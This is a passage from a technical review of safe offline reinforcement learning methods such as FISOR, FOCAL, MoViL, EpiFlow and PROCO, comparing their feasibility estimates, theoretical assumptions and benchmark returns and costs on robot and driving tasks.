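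DSRL records costs rather than distances to danger, so FISOR sets $h$ to −1 where the cost is zero and to 25 where it is positive. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, whose method FOCAL reuses this part of FISOR, gives the feasibility Bellman update as

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}.$$

The maximum carries the worst later violation back to earlier states. If a violation is certain to come in $k$ steps, the value is $26\gamma^k - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 24.7 one step before the violation and 8.5 a hundred steps before it, and it is below zero when the violation is more than 324 steps away. Discounting therefore makes a certain but very distant violation look harmless. This may seldom matter in driving, where a car can usually still avoid a crash that far away.

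$V_h(s')$ should be the value of the safest action available in the next state. Searching over all possible actions would bring back the cost critics' problem with unfamiliar actions. FISOR looks only at recorded actions and fits $V_h$ with a lopsided squared error,

$$\bigl|\,\omega - \mathbb 1(u > 0)\,\bigr|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

FOCAL uses $\omega = 0.9$, so an error counts nine times as much when $V_h$ is above the value of a recorded action as when it is below. $V_h$ therefore settles near the low end of the recorded values. This is reversed expectile regression; the ordinary version, used for reward critics, settles near the high end.

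The low-end estimate $V_h$ is still some way above the minimum. Suppose a share $p$ of the recorded actions in a state lead to a violation and have a value of about 25, while the others are permanently safe and have a value of −1. The fitted $V_h$ is then positive whenever $p$ exceeds 26 per cent, so a state in which 70 per cent of the recorded actions are safe is wrongly counted as infeasible. Raising $\omega$ to 0.99 would move the threshold to 80 per cent, but the estimate would then depend on fewer data points.

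FISOR trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(A/\tau)$, as LexiSafe does. Here $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over what is typical in its state, and $\tau$ is a constant. The advantage is in reward for feasible states and in safety for infeasible ones. The policy is a diffusion model, which can represent several separate good actions in one state. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a simpler network might average the two and produce a path into the obstacle.

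Diffusion is slow because each action takes several rounds of noise removal. On a walking-robot task, FISOR took about 18 seconds for 1,000 steps, while FOCAL took 1.43 seconds.

### Shaping the actions that the policy can generate

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds the constraint into the model that generates actions. Its method, LSPC, generates them from short codes with a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of network that CPQ uses to detect unfamiliar actions. Training prioritises reconstructing safe actions, so the usual codes should decode to safe behaviour. One version, LSPC-S, uses these actions directly. The other, LSPC-O, searches the codes that the safe model permits for those that earn high reward. Safety in both versions depends on the decoder, because nothing else prevents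 a permitted code from decoding to a dangerous action.

FOCAL uses the same kind of generator with FISOR's kind of critics. Its main change is to replace the exponential weights with the slope of the critic. For a recorded action $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s, \hat a) \ \text{ in feasible states}, \qquad \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s, \hat a) \ \text{ in infeasible ones}.$$

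The first term keeps the new action close to the recorded one. The second moves it towards higher reward or lower danger, depending on the state, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_h$ set how far. Weighted imitation can only choose among recorded actions, whereas the slope also gives a direction in which to adjust them. FOCAL leaves out steps where its two safety estimates conflict, as well as dangerous actions recorded in feasible states.

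When the policy runs, FOCAL decodes 16 candidate actions, discards those with a positive danger estimate, and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest danger estimate. As the state approaches the boundary of the feasible set, FOCAL also narrows the range of the codes it decodes into actions, so the candidates become more typical of the data.

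The argument for using slopes is that they limit the effect of errors in the critics. In weighted imitation, if the error in $A$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, it multiplies the weight by a random factor with a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 2.2. If the error's standard deviation doubles, the factor's mean and standard deviation rise to 7.4 and 54, so a few overrated actions can dominate training. The same change only doubles FOCAL's bound on the spread of its update. Practical versions of weighted imitation, including FISOR's, cap the weights, which limits the spread but gives all actions above the cap the same weight.

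### Nested safe sets and a check on each action

MoViL, Wang and Zhang's method, avoids estimating a worst violation. It starts from the set $\mathcal K_0$ of states that are safe now and repeatedly removes states with no safe way forward:

$$\mathcal K_{k+1} = \{\, s \in \mathcal K_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal K_k \text{ with certainty} \,\}.$$

A state in $\mathcal K_k$ allows at least $k$ more safe steps. The sets can only shrink as $k$ grows, and under the conditions of the theorem below, they converge to the set of all feasible states.

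With only a dataset, MoViL approximates each round in the following way:

1. It labels a recorded step 1 if no violation occurred and the next state belongs to the previous set, and 0 otherwise.
2. A network learns the probability of a 1 in each state, and a calibration step on separate data corrects its bias.
3. The state stays in the set if this probability is at least $p_{\min}$, normally 0.1, or if its own recorded trajectory continued safely for $k$ steps.

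The second condition in step 3 matters because removal is permanent. Wrongly excluding one state can remove the only recorded escape route from the states before it, so those states are removed too. The labels are always 0 or 1, however far ahead the method looks, so it doesn't give distant dangers less weight the way discounting does.

MoViL learns its policy separately and much more simply. It discards trajectories with a cost above 10, keeps the 20% of the rest with the highest return, and trains the policy to imitate them. Before each action, another pair of networks estimates the probability that the action leads safely into the final set. If the probability is at least 0.99, the car takes that action. Otherwise, it takes whichever of ten similar actions has the lowest predicted cost. The replacement doesn't have to pass the check, so the car may act even when no option is certified.

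### One value for return and safety

FISOR and MoViL judge safety and return separately and then combine the answers. EpiFlow, the method of Tayal and colleagues, asks what return is possible from a state if every later state must be safe. It uses an extra number $z$, a return the policy must reach, and the value

$$\hat V(s,z) = \max_{\pi} \min\Bigl\{ \textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - z,\ \min_t \gamma^t \ell(s_t) \Bigr\},$$

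where $\ell$ is negative in unsafe states. The value is zero or more only if some policy earns at least $z$ and never violates the constraint. In the two-action task, the careful action meets every target up to 6. A target of 7 would require the fast action, which violates the constraint, so the highest feasible target is 6. Mathematicians call the region on and above a function's graph its epigraph, hence the name.

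Learning this function is awkward. It satisfies a recursion from one step to the next,

$$\hat V(s,z) = \min\Bigl\{ \ell(s),\ \gamma \max_a \hat V(s', z') \Bigr\}, \qquad z' = \frac{z - r}{\gamma},$$

but so does a function that ignores $z$ and measures safety alone. In the experiments of Tayal and colleagues, networks trained on the recursion drifted towards that solution. They therefore add a penalty whenever $\hat V(s,z)$ exceeds either the highest unconstrained return minus $z$ or the safety value of the state. The final policy maximises the estimated value at the highest feasible target. It learns to stay near the data from a flow-matching model, a generator that turns random noise into actions like the recorded ones.

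### Where the return goes missing

The Dubins car is simple enough for Wang and Zhang to compute the true feasible set numerically and count each method's errors. FVI, the third method in the table, has access to the car's equations of motion.

| Method | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
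| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

FISOR's only errors were rejections of feasible states. In those states it would have tried to reduce danger that didn't exist, which would have lowered return. Wang and Zhang attribute the errors to its zero threshold, which doesn't match the true boundary. The expectile calculation above suggests one reason for the mismatch. Their data contain random steering near the obstacle, so in many feasible states a large share of the recorded actions lead to a collision.

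MoViL avoids most of this loss but accepts about one unsafe state in 240. Both results come from favourable data, with 200,000 steps, starting points concentrated near the obstacle and the full range of steering. The test measures sets of states and does not directly measure return.

On harder tasks, critics of this type both miss dangers and raise false alarms. The FOCAL experiments compare the danger estimate at each step with whether a violation followed later in the episode. On DroneRun, FOCAL classed the action as safe in 25.7 per cent of the steps that preceded a violation, and as dangerous in 32.4 per cent of the steps that no violation followed. FOCAL takes an action it classes as dangerous only when it classes all 16 candidates as dangerous. In about a third of the steps that no violation followed, therefore, the drone ignored reward and took the least dangerous candidate. Some of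 these warnings may have been right, since the drone's later actions also affect whether a violation occurs.

More caution doesn't always make a policy safer. On DroneCircle, Wang and Zhang raised $p_{\min}$ from 0.005 to 0.2, so that a state needed more recorded safe continuations to stay in the set. Cost fell substantially, and return fell too. At 0.3, return fell further but cost rose again, probably because the check rejected so many actions that the fallback took over. Across the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, a policy that always chose the lowest predicted cost had a much lower return and a higher cost than full MoViL. On CarCircle, return was stable up to a threshold of 0.1 and then declined with little reduction in cost, while on a driving task the threshold had little effect.

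In one of EpiFlow's experiments, making every episode safe reduced return only slightly. Tayal and colleagues simulate a boat that crosses a river with a current and two obstacles. With the expectile parameter at 0.5, which reflects average recorded behaviour, 88.9 per cent of episodes were safe. Raising it to 0.9 made all of them safe and lowered return from −485.9 to −496.1. The worst and best recorded returns are almost 1,800 apart, so this is a loss of less than 0.01 on the normalised scale.

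To separate the contributions of the value and the policy, Tayal and colleagues also combine FISOR's safety value with EpiFlow's policy training and compare the hybrid with both originals. Entries are normalised return/normalised cost.

| Task | FISOR | Hybrid | EpiFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.13 | 0.82 / 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 |
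| Ant | 0.65 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.00 |
| CarPush1 | 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.06 |
| Mean return over nine tasks | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

About a third of the improvement in return came from the new way of training the policy and two thirds from the new value function, so FISOR lost return at both stages. On the boat task, the new policy training produced most of the reduction in cost but barely increased return.

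FOCAL's ablation examines the same final stage. It keeps the critics, the choice of training steps and the selection of candidates, and replaces only the slope term with capped exponential weights. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the weighted version's cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points, while FOCAL's stayed below it. This supports the argument about unstable updates, at least for cost. A steadier cost is useful in practice because someone who can't test in the simulator doesn't know at which points in training the policy exceeds the limit. The evidence covers only two tasks, with three training runs each.

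### Hopper, Swimmer and the return that is avoidably lost

The next table, from the main FOCAL comparison, shows how much the loss depends on the method. The cost limit is 10 for the first four tasks and 5 for driving.

| Task | FISOR | LSPC | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopperVelocity | 0.14 / 0.55 | 0.73 / 0.45 | 0.83 / 0.00 |
| SwimmerVelocity | −0.04 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| AntVelocity | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.00 |
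| CarGoal1 | 0.49 / 0.83 | 0.28 / 1.17 | 0.61 / 0.80 |
| MetaDrive average (9 tasks) | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

On HopperVelocity, a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit. FISOR's low return there can't be the price of safety, because FOCAL earned 0.69 more from the same dataset with no measured violations. The two methods learn danger in the same way, which points to the policy stage. With a single candidate action instead of 16, FOCAL had a return of 0.50 and a cost of 0.40. Choosing among candidates therefore accounts for 0.33 of the difference, and FOCAL's other changes for the remaining 0.36. (EpiFlow had a return of only 0.15 on Hopper in its own tests, under a different protocol.)

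SwimmerVelocity looks like the opposite case. FISOR and FOCAL both had zero cost, but with returns of −0.04 and 0.13, their swimming robots achieved very little. These two results might suggest that safe swimming has to be slow.

LSPC's result is evidence against that. Its mean cost is 0.62, with a standard deviation of 1.07 over three training runs. As with O3SRL on DroneRun, this spread means that two runs had practically zero cost and the third had about 1.86. The standard deviation of the returns is 0.21, so no run could have earned less than about 0.37. The two runs with almost no measured cost therefore each earned nearly three times FOCAL's return or more. Some of the loss on Swimmer is avoidable too, although LSPC produced an unsafe policy in one of the three runs.

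FOCAL doesn't outperform FISOR on every task. Its return was lower on AntVelocity, and on the driving tasks it had nearly three times the cost for about the same return. In Wang and Zhang's tests on the same driving tasks, MoViL averaged a return of 0.58 at a cost of 0.03, against FISOR's 0.40 at 0.38. Much of MoViL's return probably comes from its choice of trajectories to clone. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the clone without any safety check had a higher return than the full method, but its cost was near the limit, and adding the check lowered both.

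Reachability methods also depend on training data that includes unsafe behaviour. One FOCAL experiment kept only the 20 per cent of trajectories with the lowest cost. Measured cost was zero on all three tasks, but return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on HopperVelocity and from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity. Return on HalfCheetahVelocity hardly changed. Without examples near the boundary, the critics have less data from which to learn how fast the robot may go. The discarded trajectories may also have included the best examples of running, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

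### What the theorems assume

Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, their nested sets converge to the true feasible set if one knows where each action leads. A second theorem, for learning from data, requires deterministic transitions, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also requires behaviour support, meaning that in every state of the safe set to be recovered, the recorded behaviour stays in that set with probability at least $\alpha$. The network may overestimate this probability by less than $p_{\min}$ and underestimate it by at most $\alpha - p_{\min}$.

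With $p_{\min} = 0.1$, an overestimate of 0.1 in a single state in any round is enough to break the guarantee. Nobody can rule out such an error in every state of a car described by 261 numbers. The data may also contain too few examples of a safe action. If only 2 per cent of recorded drivers braked hard enough before a bend, the method may reject the approach to that bend although braking would be safe, which lowers return. Random traffic can cause the opposite error. A recorded trajectory may have stayed safe by luck, and because MoViL protects such trajectories, it then keeps a dangerous state in the set.

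FISOR's scale also allows some risk of violation. If an action has a one-off risk $q$ of an immediate violation and is otherwise safe, its average value is roughly $25q - (1-q)$. This is negative for any risk below 3.8 per cent, so an action with a 3 per cent chance of violation still counts as feasible.

EpiFlow's theorem also assumes deterministic transitions. Tayal and colleagues explain that a robust version would need the worst possible next state, but a dataset records only the one that happened. Their discounting preserves the sign of the safety value but leaves the network little margin for error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the exact value is about −0.05 for a state with an unavoidable violation 300 steps ahead and 0 for a state that is safe forever, so a small fitting error can make the network mistake one for the other.

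One proposition about FOCAL bounds how far the training target can move from a recorded action and how much its estimated danger can rise. The estimate can still end up slightly above zero, and it comes from the learned critic, so the bound doesn't cover the true danger. The bound also doesn't apply to the actions that FOCAL generates when it runs. The selection step would almost certainly find a safe action if the danger critic were exact, safe actions had some chance of being drawn, and the number of candidates grew without limit. FOCAL draws 16 candidates and scores them with the critic that missed a quarter of the dangerous steps on DroneRun. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* therefore claims no state-wise guarantee for the deployed policy, and Tayal and colleagues also describe EpiFlow's safety as empirical.

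## Do low violation rates hold across benchmarks, datasets and cost limits?

FISOR maximises return only in states it classifies as feasible. How often it stays within the cost limit depends on which tasks researchers choose. It did so on all 26 tasks in the FOCAL comparison, 16 of 17 in MoViL's, and 34 of 38 in *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), the only one of the three comparisons to cover the whole benchmark.

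| Comparison | Tasks | Cost limits | Training runs and test episodes | Within the limit on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 26 (9 Safety-Gymnasium, 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym, 9 MetaDrive) | 10 for Safety-Gymnasium, 5 for the rest | 3 runs, 20 episodes each | FISOR, FOCAL |
| MoViL | 17 (8 Bullet-Safety-Gym, 9 MetaDrive) | 10 | 3 runs, 20 episodes each | MoViL, GSCO |
| DexDICE | 38 | 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task | 5 runs, 50 episodes | none |

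### The tasks that fail

FOCAL's comparison leaves out 12 DSRL tasks: all eight with the point robot, and the four in which a car pushes objects or drives in circles in Safety-Gymnasium. MoViL's comparison leaves out Safety-Gymnasium. Wang and Zhang found that on all 17 of their tasks, the limit was met by both MoViL and GSCO, which restricts a generative policy through geometric constraints on its internal codes. FISOR exceeded the limit only on EasyDense, an easy road in dense traffic. Its normalised cost there was 1.26, or a mean cost of 12.6, about ten times its mean cost on the same task in the FOCAL comparison.

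FOCAL's comparison leaves out 12 of the tasks in the 38-task comparison, including three that FISOR failed there. On PointGoal1, FISOR narrowly exceeded the limit, with a normalised cost of 1.06. In PointCircle1 and PointCircle2, a point robot earns reward by circling and must not cross a boundary. FISOR's normalised costs on these two tasks were 3.94 and 2.23. The limits were 40 and 80 respectively, so its mean costs were about 158 and 178. FISOR failed both circle tasks badly even though these limits were much looser than those it met in the other two comparisons.

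PointCircle1 can be done safely, since CDT and TraC both stayed within the limit there, with returns of 0.57 and 0.52 against FISOR's 0.40. A shortage of safe examples may have contributed to FISOR's violation, because only 19 per cent of the recorded trajectories stay within the limit, the lowest share on any of the 38 tasks. But the share on HopperVelocity is 21 per cent at the same limit, and FISOR met a stricter limit on that task in the FOCAL comparison.

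TraC met the limit on 30 tasks in tests by Seo and colleagues, compared with 34 in tests by Gong and colleagues. The additional failures include PointButton1, PointButton2 and PointCircle2, with normalised costs of 1.08, 1.11 and 1.19. On the two button tasks, the cost exceeded the limit by less than the standard error over five training runs, so TraC could easily meet the limit on either task in a repeat test. COptiDICE met the limit on 19 tasks and CDT on 20.

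### What compliance earns

Average returns in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* show how much the return given up to avoid constraint violations varies between benchmark suites. Entries are normalised return/normalised cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit (of 26) |
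|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 15 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 12 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 10 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 | 2 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 | 1 |
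| BC-All | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 |

FOCAL's return was about 0.15 higher than FISOR's on both robot suites, and the two methods kept the same number of tasks within the cost limit. On the driving tasks, their returns were about the same. Exceeding the limit didn't reliably raise return. On Safety-Gymnasium, BC-All's return was only 0.02 higher than FOCAL's, at about 20 times the cost.

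On individual tasks, however, some of the unsafe methods had far higher returns. The gap was extreme on EasySparse, an easy road with little traffic. BCQ-Lag had a return of 0.99 at 14 times the permitted cost and COptiDICE had 0.94 at 18 times, while FISOR had 0.38 and FOCAL 0.26. On AntRun, CDT had a cost of 1.88 and a return of 0.70, about twice FOCAL's 0.34. On DroneCircle, BCQ-Lag had a return of 0.95 at a cost of 18.56, and FOCAL had 0.54 at zero cost.

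Part of the gap in return on EasySparse is avoidable. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, a Lagrangian version of BCQ had a return of 0.94 on this task, but its cost was more than nine times the limit. FISOR had a return of 0.41, and MoViL had 0.56 with no measured cost. It is unknown how much of the remaining 0.38 difference between MoViL and BCQ a safe policy could close.

MoViL can also get less return than the cost limit allows. It had or tied for the highest return among compliant methods on nine of the 17 tasks. On BallRun, CDT stayed within the limit with a normalised cost of 0.86 and a return of 0.88, while MoViL had zero cost and a return of 0.30. The benchmark permits CDT's policy, so by its standard MoViL gave up 0.58 of return. But MoViL aims for zero violations, and CDT's result doesn't show that a better policy exists for that aim.

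Seo and colleagues write that FISOR and TraC "pay a notable return cost" even where the data contain safe trajectories with high return. For each task, they calculated the 90th percentile of return among the safe trajectories. This normalised return was 0.72 on PointGoal1, where TraC earned 0.35, and 0.66 on PointButton1, where FISOR earned 0.06.

Those trajectories overstate what a policy can achieve if they had lucky layouts, and the two tasks seem to differ in this respect. On PointGoal1, COptiDICE stayed within the limit and achieved a return of 0.66, so high safe return is possible there. On PointButton1, none of the eight methods compared both stayed within the limit and achieved a return above 0.15. The good recorded episodes on that task may be largely due to luck, although all eight methods could also have missed a better policy.

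### Less data and wrong labels

Liu and colleagues ran two data tests on DSRL, one with less data and one with mislabelled trajectories. Both predate FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL, the methods with the lowest violation rates, so they don't show how those methods respond to either change.

Wang and Zhang trained MoViL's safety networks on between 25 and 100 per cent of the data for three tasks, and return and cost stayed about the same. They still used a cloned policy and a cost critic trained on the full data, so the result suggests that MoViL's safety check can work with a quarter of the data but doesn't show that the whole method would perform equally well with that amount.

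Seo and colleagues designed DexDICE to learn from a small set of safe trajectories, a small set of high-return ones and a large unlabelled dataset, with no rewards or costs. A classifier learns which state-action pairs resemble the safe set, and DexDICE then imitates high-return behaviour as closely as it can within those pairs. With ten safe and ten high-return trajectories and one fixed setting, it met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks.

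Seo and colleagues varied the number of safe trajectories from two to 20 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. DexDICE's average cost exceeded the limit only with two safe trajectories, when the classifier could no longer identify the safe region reliably. The average cost stayed within the limit for every number of high-return trajectories they tried. They changed only the labelled sets, so these tests don't show how DexDICE performs when unlabelled data are scarce.

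Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. CPQ became less safe in DSRL's mislabelling test, and MoViL and TraC could be even more vulnerable because they select the low-cost trajectories with the highest returns. Suppose a dataset has 600 safe drives, and an error adds 50 reckless ones that are labelled low-cost and have the highest returns of all. MoViL clones the top fifth of low-cost drives, which would now be 130 drives, including all 50 reckless ones. Reckless drives would then make up under 8 per cent of the drives labelled low-cost, but 38 per cent of those the policy imitates.

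The comparison by Seo and colleagues includes a harsher test of labels, although they designed that test to give other methods the same information as DexDICE. They replaced the true rewards and costs with guesses. They trained one classifier to distinguish the ten safe trajectories from the full dataset and another to distinguish the ten high-return ones, then applied thresholds to the outputs to label each recorded step 0 or 1 for reward and for cost.

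| Method | Tasks within the limit, true labels | Tasks within the limit, guessed labels |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR-IL (FISOR adapted to imitation) | 35 | 4 |
| TraC | 30 | 29 |
| CDT | 20 | 20 |

FISOR-IL became risky when costs were guessed. On PointButton1, its normalised cost rose from 0.41 to 3.10 and its return from 0.03 to 0.57. When a violation is wrongly labelled as safe, the danger critic also rates the states before it as safer, which could explain the higher cost.

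The number of tasks on which TraC was safe hardly changed, but its return fell. On PointCircle1, return dropped from 0.52 to 0.09, with almost no cost in either case. TraC received guessed rewards as well as guessed costs, so the cost labels may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the example shows that a method trained on bad data can stay safe on about as many tasks while its policy earns little return.

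### Data without violations

FISOR and similar methods learn which states are unsafe from recorded violations. In practice, an operator might stop a robot whenever it is about to hit something, so the log contains no collisions, even though it includes states from which a collision was unavoidable without the operator. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* proposes a method called PROCO for this problem.

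FISOR's training rule shows why such data defeat it. FISOR sets $h$ to −1 for a state without a violation. If this holds for every recorded state, the training target is

$$(1-\gamma)(-1) + \gamma \max\{-1,\, V_h(s')\},$$

and $V_h = -1$ satisfies it everywhere. The critic learns that every state is perfectly safe, including the one just before the operator intervened, and the policy then pursues reward alone.

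The PROCO experiments used 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the unsafe data removed, except for 100 unsafe samples per task that were kept only to check PROCO's cost function. Entries give return/normalised cost, where normalised cost is mean cost divided by 10. Each figure is an average over three runs of 20 episodes.

| Method | Without PROCO | Tasks within the limit (of 17) | With PROCO | Tasks within the limit (of 17) |
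|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 |

FISOR was the safest method in the FOCAL comparison but failed all 17 tasks in another. Plain behaviour cloning also failed all 17, with an average normalised cost of 4.44, although its training data contained no violations.

The cloning result is surprising because BC-Safe, which clones only trajectories within the cost limit, is usually safe. It probably failed here because the PROCO datasets keep the safe parts of unsafe trajectories. The PROCO paper says the datasets preserve "diverse feasibility levels", which would require keeping states that lead up to a violation. Cloning safe segments failed in a similar way in *Certified Safety Curation*.

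The choice between whole trajectories and fragments may also explain an apparent conflict with FOCAL. FOCAL still had no measured violations on three running tasks after training on only the lowest-cost trajectories, while FISOR trained on the PROCO data had normalised costs between 3 and 16 on the same tasks. A whole low-cost trajectory shows how a robot keeps its cost low from start to finish, but a fragment can show a robot accelerating towards the speed limit and omit the moment when it exceeds the limit.

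PROCO replaces the missing violations with imagined ones in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the state variables and the safety rule, and writes a cost function that is stricter than the rule. The function must flag all the retained unsafe samples and an acceptable share of the safe ones. If it doesn't, the language model receives feedback and tries again.
2. Several neural networks learn from the data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
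3. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts in this learned simulator for a few steps, with noise added to its actions. PROCO keeps the imagined trajectories that the cost function flags and discards the rest.
4. The danger critic trains on the relabelled recordings and the imagined violations together, using the most dangerous of the networks' predictions for imagined steps. The reward critic and the policy use only recorded steps.

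The stricter cost function helps because prediction errors build up over imagined steps. If a violation is certain $t$ steps after a state, and FISOR's values of −1 and 25 apply, PROCO's theorem puts the critic's estimate for that state at or above

$$26\gamma^t - 1 - \gamma^t\, t\, K\delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures the prediction error and $K$ how strongly such errors affect expected danger. The bound identifies the state as dangerous only if it is positive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this requires $K\delta$ to be below about 5 for a violation five steps ahead, and below about 0.5 for one fifty steps ahead. A cost function that flags a robot slightly before it reaches an obstacle shortens the distance and so tolerates a less accurate simulator.

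Experiments with the length of the imagined trajectories are consistent with this account. Longer trajectories made no noticeable difference on running tasks, where the next state is easier to predict, but made the policy somewhat less safe on navigation tasks. Removing the learned simulator or the instruction to be strict made the policy much less safe.

With PROCO, average cost fell by 94 per cent for FISOR, 86 per cent for CAPS and 79 per cent for LSPC. The published "safety improvement" figures of 427 to 1,011 per cent give the fall in cost as a percentage of the limit rather than of the original cost.

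Adding PROCO lowers return substantially, and on some tasks this loss is avoidable. On Walker2dVelocity, LSPC trained on the violation-free data without PROCO had a return of 0.80 at zero cost. With PROCO, its return was 0.50 and its cost was more than twice the limit, while FISOR with PROCO had a return of 0.09. Cost also rose with PROCO for LSPC on HopperVelocity, from 2.19 to 5.86, and for CAPS on Walker2dVelocity, from 0.39 to 2.83.

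These increases limit the practical meaning of another of PROCO's theorems, which states that adding PROCO raises the danger estimate for a recorded state, leaves it the same or makes it positive. This rules out one cause of unsafe behaviour, but a policy that responds to the new estimates may still visit worse states. Something like this seems to have happened on HopperVelocity and Walker2dVelocity.

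PROCO also requires that someone can describe the danger in words and that a program can detect it from the state variables. This is easier for a speed limit than for a hazard in a camera image. The results also depend on which language model writes the function. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while DeepSeek R1's functions led to less safe policies.

A further experiment restored 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the unsafe data. PROCO's return stayed about the same, but its cost rose moderately because, according to the paper, the policy imitated more unsafe actions. FISOR was much less safe when unsafe data were scarce. The choice between the two methods became a trade-off only when all the unsafe data were restored, with PROCO safer and FISOR achieving a higher return. FISOR's low violation rate on DSRL therefore depends on a dataset with many unsafe examples.

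### Stricter and unfamiliar cost limits

FISOR and FOCAL train without a cost limit, so a stricter limit would have changed their scores but not their policies, assuming nobody tuned the settings to the published limit. The published costs therefore show how much stricter the limit could have been before each method exceeded it.

FISOR and FOCAL both stay within the cost limit on all 26 tasks in the FOCAL comparison, but if every limit were halved, FISOR would do so on 20 tasks and FOCAL on 12. FOCAL would exceed the halved limit on eight of the nine driving tasks, where its normalised costs ranged from 0.31 to 0.94 at a limit of 5.

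MoViL has the widest margin. Its highest normalised cost on the 17 tasks was 0.11, on CarCircle, so it would pass all of them at any limit above about 1.1. MoViL discards training trajectories with a cost above 10, and this calculation keeps that cutoff fixed. A user who wanted a limit of 2 might lower the cutoff too, which would change the cloned policy.

Methods that train for a particular limit can't be rescored this way, because a new limit gives a new policy. O3SRL, for example, adjusts its penalty to the limit and must be retrained. CDT can use a new limit without retraining, but its results on PointButton1 showed that its cost doesn't always change with the limit.

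Judging by their names, two newer methods have the same aim: constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) and constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC). The PROCO comparison includes both, with the cost limit set to zero. Before PROCO's danger estimates were added, CAPS stayed within the benchmark's threshold on one of 17 tasks, as the table above shows.

CCAC stayed within the cost limit on three tasks, but none of the three policies was useful. Their returns were 0.00 on CarGoal1, −1.51 on CarPush1 and −1.01 on AntVelocity. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CCAC had a return of 1.51 but exceeded the limit, with a mean cost of about 970.

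These results are evidence against relying on either method for protection when violations are missing from the data. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar limits, because the experiment changed the data and the limit together. The PROCO comparison does not test adaptation, which would require training each method once on the full data and then comparing measured cost with the requested limit at limits not used in training.

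### Perturbed observations and changed dynamics

Researchers have tested safe offline methods with fewer trajectories, wrong labels, missing violations and several cost limits, though rarely all of these for the same method. There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how the methods perform when sensors misread the state or a vehicle responds differently from the one in the data. The main experiments on FOCAL, MoViL and PROCO run the trained policies in the simulators that produced the data, without added sensor noise or altered physics, so their low costs don't show what would happen on a wet road or with a miscalibrated speedometer.

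A small sensor error could matter a lot on the running tasks, because their cost counts only the steps on which the robot exceeds the speed limit. Suppose a robot stays 1 per cent below the limit for 1,000 steps, so its cost is zero. If its sensor read 2 per cent too low and the robot sped up to compensate, it would exceed the limit at every step and its cost would be 1,000. The benchmark gives the same safety score of zero cost to a robot that runs at half the limit, although that robot could tolerate a far larger error.

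FOCAL narrows the range of allowed actions near danger, which might help under changed conditions. The paper presents this partly as a response to differences between the training data and the situations a policy encounters in use. On four tasks, the adaptive range kept cost within the limit, and its return was at least as high as that of any fixed range that also kept within it. This result supports the adaptive range in the original simulator, where unfamiliar situations arise only from the policy's own actions. A faulty sensor would also distort the danger estimate that controls the range.

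Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot with a laser scanner. An operator drove the robot to a goal past two obstacles and recorded 114 episodes, including ten fast, possibly unsafe runs and ten slow, safe ones. The researchers trained five methods on these recordings and tested each in ten trials.

| Method | Goal reached without collision | Time to goal | Steps too close to an obstacle |
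|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Filtered cloning | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
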